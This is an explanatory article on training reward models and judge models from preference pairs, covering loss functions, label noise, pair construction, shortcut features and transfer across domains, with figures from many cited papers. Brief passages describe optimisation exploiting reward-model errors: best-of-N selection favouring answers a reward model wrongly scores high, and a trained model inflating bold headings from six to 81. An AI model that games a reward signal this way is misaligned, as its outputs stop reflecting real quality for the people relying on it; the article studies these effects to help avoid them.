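# Training reward and judge models on narrow-domain preference data, and how far they transfer to other text

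## Preference data, reward models, judges and what transfer means

A reward model is a language model adapted to give texts a numerical score, higher for better texts. A judge model reads one or two texts and writes a verdict or grade. Developers use both to train other language models, filter data, choose among drafts of an answer, and compare systems. Both usually learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is two texts, most often answers to the same prompt, with a label that marks one as better. Researchers call the better text "chosen" and the other "rejected".

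*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a general test of reward models, includes preference labels that anyone who knows the subject can check. In one example, a user asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen answer says it is acute and scalene, while one rejected answer calls it obtuse, claiming that 80° is greater than 90°. In another, a user asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, and the rejected answers are fluent but contain invented rules, such as a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. Labels for short stories or research ideas can't be checked this way, so someone has to decide what counts as better.

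People who can decide that well are scarce, and their time is expensive. But in some domains, people produce judgements as a by-product of what they already do: forum readers vote on answers, editors revise drafts, and scientists cite some papers and ignore others. Such data is plentiful, but each source covers one kind of text, and the labels are weak because they are inferred from indirect evidence and are sometimes wrong. A developer who trains on this data to build a general judge of quality is relying on transfer, where what the model learns from one kind of text holds for another.

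### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry loss

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way to train it. The method goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In that model every item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, gives

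$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the model scores the chosen text 1.2 and the rejected text 0.2. The difference is 1, the probability is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the label were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. When the difference is 4 in the right direction, the loss falls to about 0.02, so pairs that the model already separates have almost no further influence on it. But if such a pair is mislabeled, the loss is about 4, and training pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

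The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the result, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. Because training compares answers to the same prompt, a 1.2 for a poem need not mean the same as a 1.2 for a legal answer.

The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them, and that the annotator's identity has no effect, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Real preferences often violate all of these assumptions. The single number is a particular problem for narrow data. Suppose readers of short stories value both liveliness and accuracy, but liveliness more. A model trained on stories combines the two into one score with weights that suit stories, and a user can't raise the weight on accuracy for legal text.

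### Judge models: prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A general language model can serve as a judge without further training. Lambert reproduces a widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, in which the developers instruct the model to act as an impartial judge of two answers. The model must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, ignore the answers' length and order, briefly explain its view, and finish with a letter for the better answer or for a tie. Users can read these criteria and quickly rewrite them for another kind of text, but it is less certain that the model follows them. Judges frequently change their verdict when someone swaps the order of the answers, a fault known as position bias.

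Developers can also fine-tune the model on example verdicts, so that it learns to reproduce them and picks up the habits of the person or model that wrote them. The comparison models in *JudgeLRM* (2025), for instance, include versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on a dataset of judgements with reference verdicts from GPT-4.

By 2026 the dominant method for training judges is reinforcement learning. The model reads a pair whose label the developer knows, writes out some reasoning and gives a verdict, and it receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. The training data doesn't need to include any reasoning. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges this way on 22,000 synthetic pairs, 17,000 of them built from real chatbot conversations and 5,000 from mathematics problems. For the conversation pairs, a language model produced the rejected text by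 distorting the user's instruction and then answering the distorted version. The judge saw each pair in both orders and earned an additional reward only if it judged both orders correctly. A judge model trained on preference pairs, with or without written reasoning, is also called a generative reward model.

The usual algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* for training models in mathematics. The judge model writes a group of separate judgements on the same pair, and each receives its reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight judgements are correct, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct judgement gets a value of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training then makes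 the tokens in the correct judgements more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, with a cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the group average. When all eight judgements are right, or all wrong, they share one reward, so their values are zero and the rewards make none of them more or less likely.

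Reinforcement learning on verdicts gives every token in a judgement the same credit. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, argue that this suits mathematics or code, where the criterion is obvious and the judge's main task is to apply it carefully. On subjective tasks, the verdict often depends on which criterion the judge picks, and a reward of 1 or 0 gives no direct guidance on that choice. When they trained judges on annotators' written reasons, accuracy on the subjective categories they tested was 2 to 9 percentage points higher than with reinforcement learning on verdicts.

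It is hard to say in general which of the two kinds of model is better. Lambert thinks generative reward models tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on tests. Malik and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model with only 8 billion parameters scored highest, at 84.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a prompted judge, scored 79.5%. On the mathematics questions, however, Gemini scored 89.8% and the Skywork model 77.6%. These models date from 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since.

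### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N selection

The common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model prefers the text labelled better. For reward models, *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair as correct if the text labelled better gets the higher score, and counts a tie as half correct. The size of the gap doesn't affect the result, so scores of 1.2 and 1.1 count the same as scores of 9 and 1.

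In use, a reward model often has the harder task of picking the best of many answers. Best-of-N selection generates N answers to a prompt, scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. It leaves the generating model unchanged and works with almost any model, but generating the answers takes N times as much computation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that additional samples bring diminishing returns. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that they can also do harm, since a larger N makes it easier to find an answer that scores high only because the reward model is wrong about it.

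Pairwise accuracy therefore somewhat overstates how well a model picks the best of several answers. A model that is right on 80% of pairs would pick the one good answer out of four only 51% of the time if its errors were independent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Partly for this reason, Malik and colleagues compared one chosen answer with three rejected ones in most of their test. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 generated answers per prompt on seven standard benchmarks, and the models' test scores correlated at 0.87 with their benchmark results. This is good evidence that accuracy on pairs or small sets predicts usefulness in best-of-N selection, at least when the test and the use involve similar material.

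### What "transfer" can mean

A model's source domain is the kind of text it was trained on, and its target domain is the different kind it is tested on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transfer tests from ordinary ones. In an ordinary test, researchers hold back part of a dataset and test the model on that part. The held-back pairs share the training pairs' prompt style, annotators and quirks, so a good result shows that the model has learned that dataset. In a transfer test, the model sees no examples from the target domain before the test.

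How far the target lies from the source is a separate matter, and papers that report "generalisation" have very different distances in mind.

| What changes | Example | How a model can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Physics answers, then cooking answers from the same forum | It learned facts about physics |
| Date | Stories from 2015, then from 2026 | Tastes and conventions have moved on |
| Genre | Forum answers, then short stories | Directness helps an answer and may spoil a story |
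| Annotator | Votes by hobby readers, then verdicts by professional editors | The same two texts now carry the opposite label |
| Criterion | Which abstract drew more citations, then which is more original | It scores the old quality accurately |
| Authorship | Human-written essays, then machine-written ones | Clean grammar sets good human essays apart, and all the machine-written ones have it |

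*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, distinguishes covariate shift, in which the texts change but the rule for labelling them stays the same, from what it calls label shift, in which the rule itself changes. A new topic is mostly a covariate shift, a new criterion is mostly a label shift, and a change of genre is usually both. Training on a broader range of text may fix a covariate shift, but it can't teach a model that editors disagree with hobby readers. The passage of time can cause either kind of shift. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes preferences that change with culture, growing expertise and the arrival of new annotators, and argues that a reward model with fixed weights gets worse until someone retrains it.

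One also cannot rank reward models by a general ability to transfer. Razin and colleagues trained two types on the same chat preferences. One used the usual linear layer to score text, and the other derived its score from the probability that the language model itself gives to the text. The linear-layer type performed better on paraphrased or translated test answers, but the probability-based type did as well or better on mathematics and code, which are much further from chat.

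Most published tests change several of these things at once. When a model trained on forum votes is tested on expert judgments of machine-written stories, the genre, the annotators and the authorship all change. If the model fails, its accuracy alone can't show which change was responsible.

### What a transfer result has to beat

Whether 66% accuracy in a new domain is a good result depends on the comparison. The lowest baseline is chance, which is 50% when choosing between two texts and 25% when picking the one good text among four. Chance is also 25% when a judge must be right in both orders of a pair, as on JudgeBench, a test of hard answer pairs that Whitehouse and colleagues used. On small tests, chance scores also vary more. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, counted in one order only, random guessing would usually score between about 45% and 55%.

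Beating chance is weak evidence that training helped, because modern language models can judge text before anyone trains them to. Comparing the trained model with the same base model without the extra training isolates what the preference data added. Whitehouse and colleagues report this comparison for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Their training raised its score from 69.5% to 82.7% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small errors and resistance to style, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on some 10,000 human preferences from the public voting site Chatbot Arena. Training can also lower scores. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a judge trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains scored 58.1% on chat, a domain outside that mixture, while its untrained base scored 59.4%. Compared only with chance, the trained judge's score would have looked like modest transfer. An ordinary reward model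 has no exact untrained counterpart, since its new linear layer starts with arbitrary weights. The closest substitute is the same base model prompted as a judge.

The practical alternative to training a narrow model is to use a strong general model as a judge. Whitehouse and colleagues did not train DeepSeek-R1 as a judge, yet it reached 68.0% on the Chatbot Arena preferences, more than their own trained model, which is much smaller. A narrow model that does worse than a general one may still be worth having if it is cheaper to run, but its training data has not made it the better judge. General models also improve with each generation, so a narrow model that beat them in 2024 or 2025 may no longer do so.

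The last comparison is with a model trained on the target domain itself. A transferred model that scores 62% has learned most of what it could if the in-domain model reaches only 65%, which may happen when the target labels are noisy, but 62% is a poor result if the in-domain model reaches 90%. Malik and colleagues show how much the choice of training data can matter by training the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on two general preference collections. Trained on Tulu, it scored 75.4% at spotting factual errors and 76.2% at spotting answers that miss the question. Trained on Skywork, it scored 62.5% and 92.3%. The averages over all six areas of the test were 69.4% and 70.5%, so they barely reflect these differences.

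## How graded responses become preference pairs

Much of the data developers would like to use consists of graded responses, which are texts placed on an ordered scale of quality. The grade may be a count of votes, a mark an author gave, or the tier of the journal that published a paper. Reward models learn from pairs, so developers have to convert the grades. They place all the responses to a prompt on one scale, pair responses with different grades, and mark the higher one as chosen. They drop pairs whose grades are too close to show reliably which response is better. They also balance surface features such as length, so that the chosen text isn't nearly always the longer one.

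Four answers to one prompt, graded 10, 7.5, 6 and 4, make six pairs. If the gap must be at least 2, the pair of 7.5 and 6 drops out and five remain. A developer who pairs only the best answer with the worst gets a single pair, 10 over 4. With n responses that all have different grades, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten responses make 45. Those 45 labels come from only ten grades, so one badly wrong grade can make up to nine labels wrong. Pairs from one prompt also share texts, so developers should keep them together when they split the data into training and test sets.

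### How often the labels are right

Suppose that each grade is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The difference between two grades then has an error with standard deviation s√2, and the grades come out in the right order with probability

$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For s = 1.5 this gives about 68% at a gap of 1, 83% at a gap of 2 and 97% at a gap of 4. For the four answers above it gives:

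| Pair | Gap | Probability that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 over 4 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 10 over 6 | 4 | 97% |
| 7.5 over 4 | 3.5 | 95% |
| 10 over 7.5 | 2.5 | 88% |
| 6 over 4 | 2 | 83% |
| 7.5 over 6 | 1.5 | 76% |

On average about 10% of the six labels would be wrong. Dropping the closest pair reduces that to 7.5%, and keeping only the best and worst reduces it to 0.2%. These figures are a little too low, because the formula uses the true gap, and a large gap between observed grades is often partly luck.

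The formula is a version of the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of comparisons, and it behaves much like the Bradley-Terry model. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves how much clear gaps help under both models. Regret here is the quality lost by taking the response the reward model scores highest instead of the one that is truly best. Without any assumption about gaps, the paper's bound on regret shrinks with the cube root of the model's squared error, so cutting that error a thousandfold lowers the bound only tenfold. If the best response nearly always wins clearly, the bound shrinks almost in proportion to the squared error. How clearly it wins depends on the responses themselves, so deleting close pairs from a training set doesn't make the choices on new prompts any clearer.

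Wrong labels also distort test results. If a model is truly right on a share a of pairs, and a share e of the test labels is wrong, its measured accuracy is

$$a_{\text{measured}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

The first term counts pairs where the model and the label are both right, and the second counts pairs where both are wrong and so agree. If 20% of labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and a perfect model scores 80%. If 25% of labels are wrong, a score of 65% means a true accuracy of 80%. These calculations assume that the model's mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes. If the model and the labels both favour long answers, they will agree on many wrong verdicts, and the score will be too high.

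### Random errors and shortcuts

Random label errors compress the scores a reward model learns but leave their order unchanged. Suppose someone reverses 20% of the labels at random. The Bradley-Terry loss on a clear pair is then lowest when the model gives the better text a probability of 80%, which means a score difference of ln 4, or about 1.4. With perfect labels, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew. The errors also mean that a developer needs more data to learn the same thing. If a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the developer needs roughly 1/(1−2e)² times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many when 20% are wrong.

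Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove something similar for a simple classifier. They train a student to prefer the labels of one weak teacher over those of an even weaker one. The student improves even though many individual pairs are wrong, and even if it is already better than both teachers, provided that the better teacher is right more often and the teachers' errors don't reinforce the student's own. When the data has many dimensions, errors in random directions rarely reinforce the student's.

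Errors tied to a shortcut all point the same way. A shortcut is a surface feature, such as length or formatting, that predicts the labels in a dataset without being quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong a shortcut becomes when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. If the first model's answers have some feature with probability $p_c$ and the second's with probability $p_r$, then someone who looks only at that feature guesses the label correctly with probability

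$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If 80% of the chosen answers and 30% of the rejected ones use bullet points, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels. This figure depends only on those two rates, so collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help. A check across the whole dataset can miss the problem. If the chosen answers use bullet points far more often than the rejected ones in mathematics and far less often in chat, the two differences may cancel in the total, but a model can still exploit each of them.

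Training can greatly exaggerate even a small difference of this kind. In one experiment by Geng and colleagues, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote about six bold section headings per answer before training. The researchers trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer always had three bold headings and the rejected answer always had two. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. After training, the model wrote 81 headings per answer. When they trained it on pairs in which both answers had three headings, it still wrote about six.

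Balancing is the usual defence. If the longer text is the chosen one in 700 of 1,000 pairs, deleting 400 of those 700 leaves 300 pairs of each kind, and length no longer predicts the label. A developer should balance each kind of prompt separately because of the cancelling that Curci and colleagues describe. Balancing discards many pairs, though, and where longer answers are better because they are more complete, it removes real information. It also works only for features the developer thought to measure.

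### Gap thresholds

Dropping pairs with close grades should reduce noise, and experiments support doing so up to a point. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares three sets of 5,000 pairs, in which the gap between the two answers' grades is at least 3, exactly 2 or exactly 1. On SysBench, a test of following standing instructions, models trained on these sets satisfied 83.2%, 82.9% and 80.9% of constraints, respectively. Pairs with a gap of 1 gave the worst results on every measure, probably because the language model that graded the answers made occasional mistakes, which are most likely to reverse the order of close pairs. *AIR* (2025) reports the best results from moderate gaps of 2 or 3 between two good answers. Smaller gaps added noise, while very large ones made the task too easy and led to overfitting. Both papers used the pairs to train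 language models directly, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

A threshold of 2 means different things in different datasets, because how reliably a gap gives the right order depends on its size relative to the noise. On a scale where s is 0.5, a gap of 1 already gives the right order 92% of the time. One solution is to measure each response's position in standard deviations of the scores for its prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) does this. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, along with those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it, and trains a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings.

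### Every pair, or only the best and worst

With K graded responses, only 2/K of all pairs include the best one, which is half of the pairs for four responses and a fifth for ten. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) pairs the best response with each of the rest. It treats the other pairs mainly as noise, since a middling response is chosen in some and rejected in others. That makes sense for a model that only has to find the best option. But a reward model has to score every response, and it learns where the middle of the scale lies from pairs such as 7.5 over 4 and 6 over 4.

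Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse this trade-off for pairs that set the best of N sampled responses against either the worst or a random one of the others. With a larger N, the model learns larger score differences between responses. In an idealised setting, the difference between two responses grows by about $\ln(F_1/F_2)$ with each additional sample, where $F$ is the share of all possible responses that a response equals or beats. If those shares are 90% and 45%, the difference grows by about ln 2, or 0.69, per sample. Large differences are easy to learn from few pairs, but as N grows, nearly all the comparisons involve extremes, and the data contains little information about how two decent answers compare.

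They advise using a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On real chat prompts, the only advantage of a small N was that it needed fewer generated answers. Training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with N = 16, with half as many generated answers. Small N never overtook large N in accuracy on the real data, possibly because the test pairs didn't depend much on the middle of the scale. Comparisons in the middle should matter more for a judge that must choose between two competent drafts.

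The choice of responses matters as well as the choice of pairs. When Pukdee and colleagues trained on safety data, adding low-scoring responses to the pool raised accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Their explanation is that training separates harmful responses from acceptable ones more widely when more responses fall between the two in quality. Another way to choose pairs is by how the two texts differ. *DCRM* (2025) searches all combinations of candidate responses with a heuristic for pair quality. In most settings, this gave a larger share of relevant differences, such as in helpfulness, and a smaller share of irrelevant ones.

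### Best and worst of many samples

If no grades exist, developers can produce them without asking anyone to compare texts. In *West-of-N*, an early method, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) extended a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model on half of the comparisons. For each post in the other half, they generated 64 summaries with a language model and used the preference model in a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst. They then trained a new reward model on equal numbers of human-compared pairs and best-worst pairs.

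Accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose from 70.9% to 72.5%. With only two summaries per post, it fell to 70.2%. This is consistent with the noise arithmetic, because two random summaries are often close in quality and the preference model had to label them anyway. Pairing the best summary with a random one gave 69.5%, but that version was better than the original reward model at picking the best of 64 summaries, so accuracy on human pairs did not fully predict usefulness.

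The gain of 1.6 percentage points only brought the new reward model level with its teacher, the preference model that labelled the new pairs, which was itself 72.5% accurate. The teacher reads two texts together, whereas the new model scores one text at a time, as reinforcement learning requires. Pace and colleagues also prove that if the teacher's probabilities are never off by more than ε, then with enough samples the label is right with probability at least 1−2ε, or 80% for ε = 0.1. Keeping only the pairs about which the teacher was most confident improved results further. No such filter can remove a wrong preference about which the teacher is confident, and choosing the highest-scoring of 64 samples may well favour texts that fit that preference. The researchers looked for a decline as the number of samples grew and found none up to 64.

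### Writing a better or worse answer on purpose

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) chose the preference label before generating the second answer, the reverse of the usual order. They had a language model write one answer, then decided whether the next should be better or worse. They told the model to rewrite the first answer accordingly and gave it a list of aspects such as relevance, completeness and accuracy. Language models are fairly reliable at following explicit instructions to improve or worsen a text, so this method should produce fewer wrong labels than asking a model to judge two finished answers.

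They compared this with three other ways of making pairs, adding each kind of pair to a dataset's original pairs. The figures below are the accuracies of the smallest Gemini model of the time on held-out original pairs. UltraFeedback contains 64,000 prompts, each with four answers graded by GPT-4.

| Training pairs | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 63.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
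| Plus two samples labelled by a language model | 61.3% | 76.2% | 73.8% |
| Plus best and worst of N samples | 60.9% | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Plus answers to a good and a bad prompt | 64.1% | 88.7% | 76.6% |
| Plus a second answer written to be better or worse | 68.0% | 90.2% | 77.3% |

The new method came first on all three datasets, but its synthetic pairs alone reached only 61.3%, 74.6% and 71.5%, less than the original pairs alone. On the question-answering data, the gain depended on the list of aspects. When Shen and colleagues replaced the list with general words such as "good" and "bad", accuracy fell back to 63.7%, so the added pairs gave no improvement. To transfer the method to a new domain, a developer therefore has to know which aspects matter there before writing the list. The chosen answers still tended to be longer than the rejected ones.

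The high accuracies on UltraFeedback are partly due to the pairing rule. Shen and colleagues paired the best of the four answers with the worst and required a gap of at least 1.5 between their grades, in the test data as well. Pace and colleagues used the same grades but paired the best answer with a random one of the other three, which leaves many more pairs with similar grades. Accuracies on the two versions aren't comparable, although both are called UltraFeedback.

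### Combining simple labelling rules

Preference pairs can also be labelled with short programs called labelling functions, which take less computation than using a model to judge or rewrite responses. Each function compares two responses and either picks one or abstains. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, wrote functions that pick the longer response, the one with more numbers, the one that is harder to read, or the one with fewer offensive words. They tested these on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. The length function picked a response in 89% of pairs (its coverage), and 52% of those picks were correct (its accuracy). The offensive-words function had an accuracy of 60% but a coverage of only 1.3%.

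A statistical program called a label model then combines the verdicts. It estimates how accurate the functions are and how much they overlap, and gives each pair a probability that one response is better. Developers can discard pairs whose probability is close to 50%. The combined labels were right on 53% of pairs in HH-RLHF and on 68% in the much smaller set of human judgements from MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, the length rule alone did slightly better, at 70%.

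These weak labels helped only when original ones were scarce. Starting from 2,419 original UltraFeedback pairs, Hauptvogel and colleagues added 1,890 confident weak labels, and the reward model's F1 score, a measure close to accuracy here, rose from 61.3% to 63.4%. Adding 21,242 weak labels instead lowered it to 59.3%. On HH-RLHF, with 7,236 or more original pairs, weak labels brought no gain. The largest improvement, from 71.2% to 78.2% on MT-Bench, was measured on only 386 test examples.

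Labels like these consist entirely of shortcuts, and their mistakes reflect this. For a question about what year Nebraska joined the union, the label model preferred the chatbot answer "What year?" to "1867". The grading formula can also introduce a shortcut unintentionally. The length rule was right on 57% of pairs in a version of UltraFeedback that used GPT-4's overall grades, and on 67% in a version that averaged GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.

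### Assuming that the larger or better prompted model wins

Developers can also grade an answer by the model and prompt that produced it. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) generated answers with five setups of Meta's original LLaMA, which varied in size (7, 13 or 30 billion parameters) and in the number of example conversations in the prompt. They assumed that larger models with more and better examples give better answers, ranked each set of five answers accordingly, and kept about 13,000 pairs after filtering.

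A reward model trained on these pairs agreed with people on 65.2% of the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, compared with 71.8% for one trained on 43,835 human comparisons from the same dataset. Always choosing the longer answer scored 59.4%. The first model's score fell to 55.5%, below the length rule, without a filter that removed evasive answers and most pairs in which the supposedly better answer was unusually short. The assumed ranking was also doubtful in places. In a separate test judged by GPT-4, the 7-billion-parameter model with a carefully written prompt won more often than the 30-billion-parameter model with an ordinary one.

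Geng and colleagues revived the idea in 2025 with newer models and only two sources. For each prompt, the chosen answer came from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and the rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o's verdicts matched 80.5% of these labels. Training Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the pairs by DPO raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, with answers from much larger models and grades from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. Replacing the size labels with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers gave 62.9, so the wrong labels apparently did little harm.

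They also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap between the paired models grew, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion or 14-billion one made the trained model worse. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap in ability between the two generating models from the gap in quality within a single pair, which such experiments do not separate. Even when one model is much better on average, many pairs can contain two equally good or equally bad answers. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found many such pairs on search and reasoning questions with checkable answers. Only 18% to 24% of the pairs labelled by model size contained one correct and one incorrect answer, and in most of the others both were incorrect. Training on pairs from one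 family of search models lowered the trained model's score.

Curci and colleagues report a more general failure when they took the prompts from an existing dataset for OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and replaced the answers with pairs from two models of different sizes, labelled by size. Training on the original data, which had answers from many models and verdicts from a language model judge, raised OLMo 2's average score by 4.8 percentage points. The size-labelled pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 82% of the Qwen pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo pairs had no such length bias, but the chosen and rejected answers often differed in formatting. On mathematics questions, a simple classifier using only features such as bold type and hash signs separated chosen from rejected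 answers well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

This conflicts with Geng and colleagues, who also matched the judged data on a larger OLMo 2 model. The two groups used different pairs of generating models, and the formula for shortcuts suggests that this could matter a great deal, since style predicts the label less well when the two models write alike. Curci and colleagues did not test whether scores recovered when the shortcuts were removed directly, but they did replace the two generating models with nine, ranked by benchmark results instead of size. This improved the average for three of the four models they trained, though it still fell well short of the judged data. With nine models, one that often uses bullet points sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points predict the label less well. But if stronger models generally write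 longer answers, length will still predict the label no matter how many models a developer uses.

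## Votes on question-and-answer forums as training for general preferences

Forum readers judge far more answers than any developer could pay people to compare. On StackExchange, a network of more than 170 boards on subjects from programming to physics, readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can accept one. A question with several answers therefore provides a set of graded responses.

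### Pretraining on forum votes in 2021

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) used forum votes to help train reward models for a general assistant with fewer human comparisons, since they expected good comparisons to be expensive. They added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary language-model training and training on human comparisons. In this stage, the model learned from millions of pairs built from public data.

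"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" scored each StackExchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted it. Answers with a negative vote count got −1. Sampling two answers with different scores then gave 5.8 million training pairs. Because of the logarithm, the gap in votes needed to form a pair grows with the number of votes. Unaccepted answers with 1 and 2 upvotes score 1 and 2 and can form a pair, while unaccepted answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7 and can't.

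The 1.1 million Reddit pairs came from communities chosen for quality. Each pair consisted of two comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes was labelled better. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia changes that an editor had undone as suspected vandalism, with the restored section labelled better than the version it replaced.

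They pretrained models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters on these pairs, then fine-tuned each on small target datasets. These covered choosing the better of two summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a described event (a test called HellaSwag), and five sets of ethical judgements. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pretraining on the combined data clearly raised accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters and had no noticeable effect on smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs the benefit was smaller. Forum answers look nothing like HellaSwag, so the models had learned something fairly general. The experiment shows that pretraining on votes can help when there are few target labels. But every model saw examples from the target domain before its test, so it remains unclear whether a model trained on votes alone is a good judge.

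The format of the pretraining pairs affected accuracy. The researchers compared ordinary "ranked" pairs, in which text A beats text B, with a "binary" version that splits each pair into two. In the first, text A labelled "GOOD" beats text A labelled "BAD", and in the second, text B labelled "BAD" beats text B labelled "GOOD". The model then learns only to classify each text as good or bad, without comparing A with B. Binary pretraining gave accuracies about 5 percentage points higher on average than ranked pretraining after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and about 2 points higher after 5,000.

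This surprised some of the team. Their explanation is that a model pretrained on ranked pairs learns a detailed ordering of forum posts, much of which it has to unlearn when the new task orders texts differently. They tested this on 676 made-up symbols with a random ranking. They pretrained models on versions of the ranking with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned them on the original. Models pretrained on versions with more swaps needed more fine-tuning examples, and with enough swaps they did worse than models with no pretraining. Binary pretraining did about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled ranking. A coarse label is therefore a safer choice for developers who don't know how far the target's criteria differ from the forum's.

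Two other experiments suggest that the models were also learning shortcuts. Compared with models without any pretraining, those that Askell and colleagues pretrained with the preference loss alone did better with very few fine-tuning examples but eventually did worse. Adding an ordinary language-modelling loss, which trains the model to predict the words of the better text, made pretraining help consistently, although that loss had almost no effect on its own. They suspect that the preference loss by itself leads models to learn trivial features such as length and word frequencies.

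In the second experiment, they replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model. Transfer to HellaSwag improved significantly and transfer to summaries improved somewhat, while results on the ethics sets were mixed. All of HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries are machine-written, but none of the ethics texts are. The model trained on these pairs had probably learned in part to recognise machine writing, which helps only when the worse text is machine-written.

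### Three forums compared

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University tested models trained on forum votes without further training on target examples. They sampled two responses to each post at random and marked the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as chosen. On StackExchange, the asker's acceptance counted as one extra upvote. They set no minimum vote gap, but many posts still dropped out because most have only one reply and many replies have no votes.

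They describe their approach as consistent with the binary one from 2021, but they applied the Bradley-Terry loss to ordinary pairs, which Askell and colleagues called ranked, and mention no additional language-modelling loss. Judging by the 2021 results, this should have transferred badly, yet it worked well. Much better base models may be the reason, but neither paper isolates their effect.

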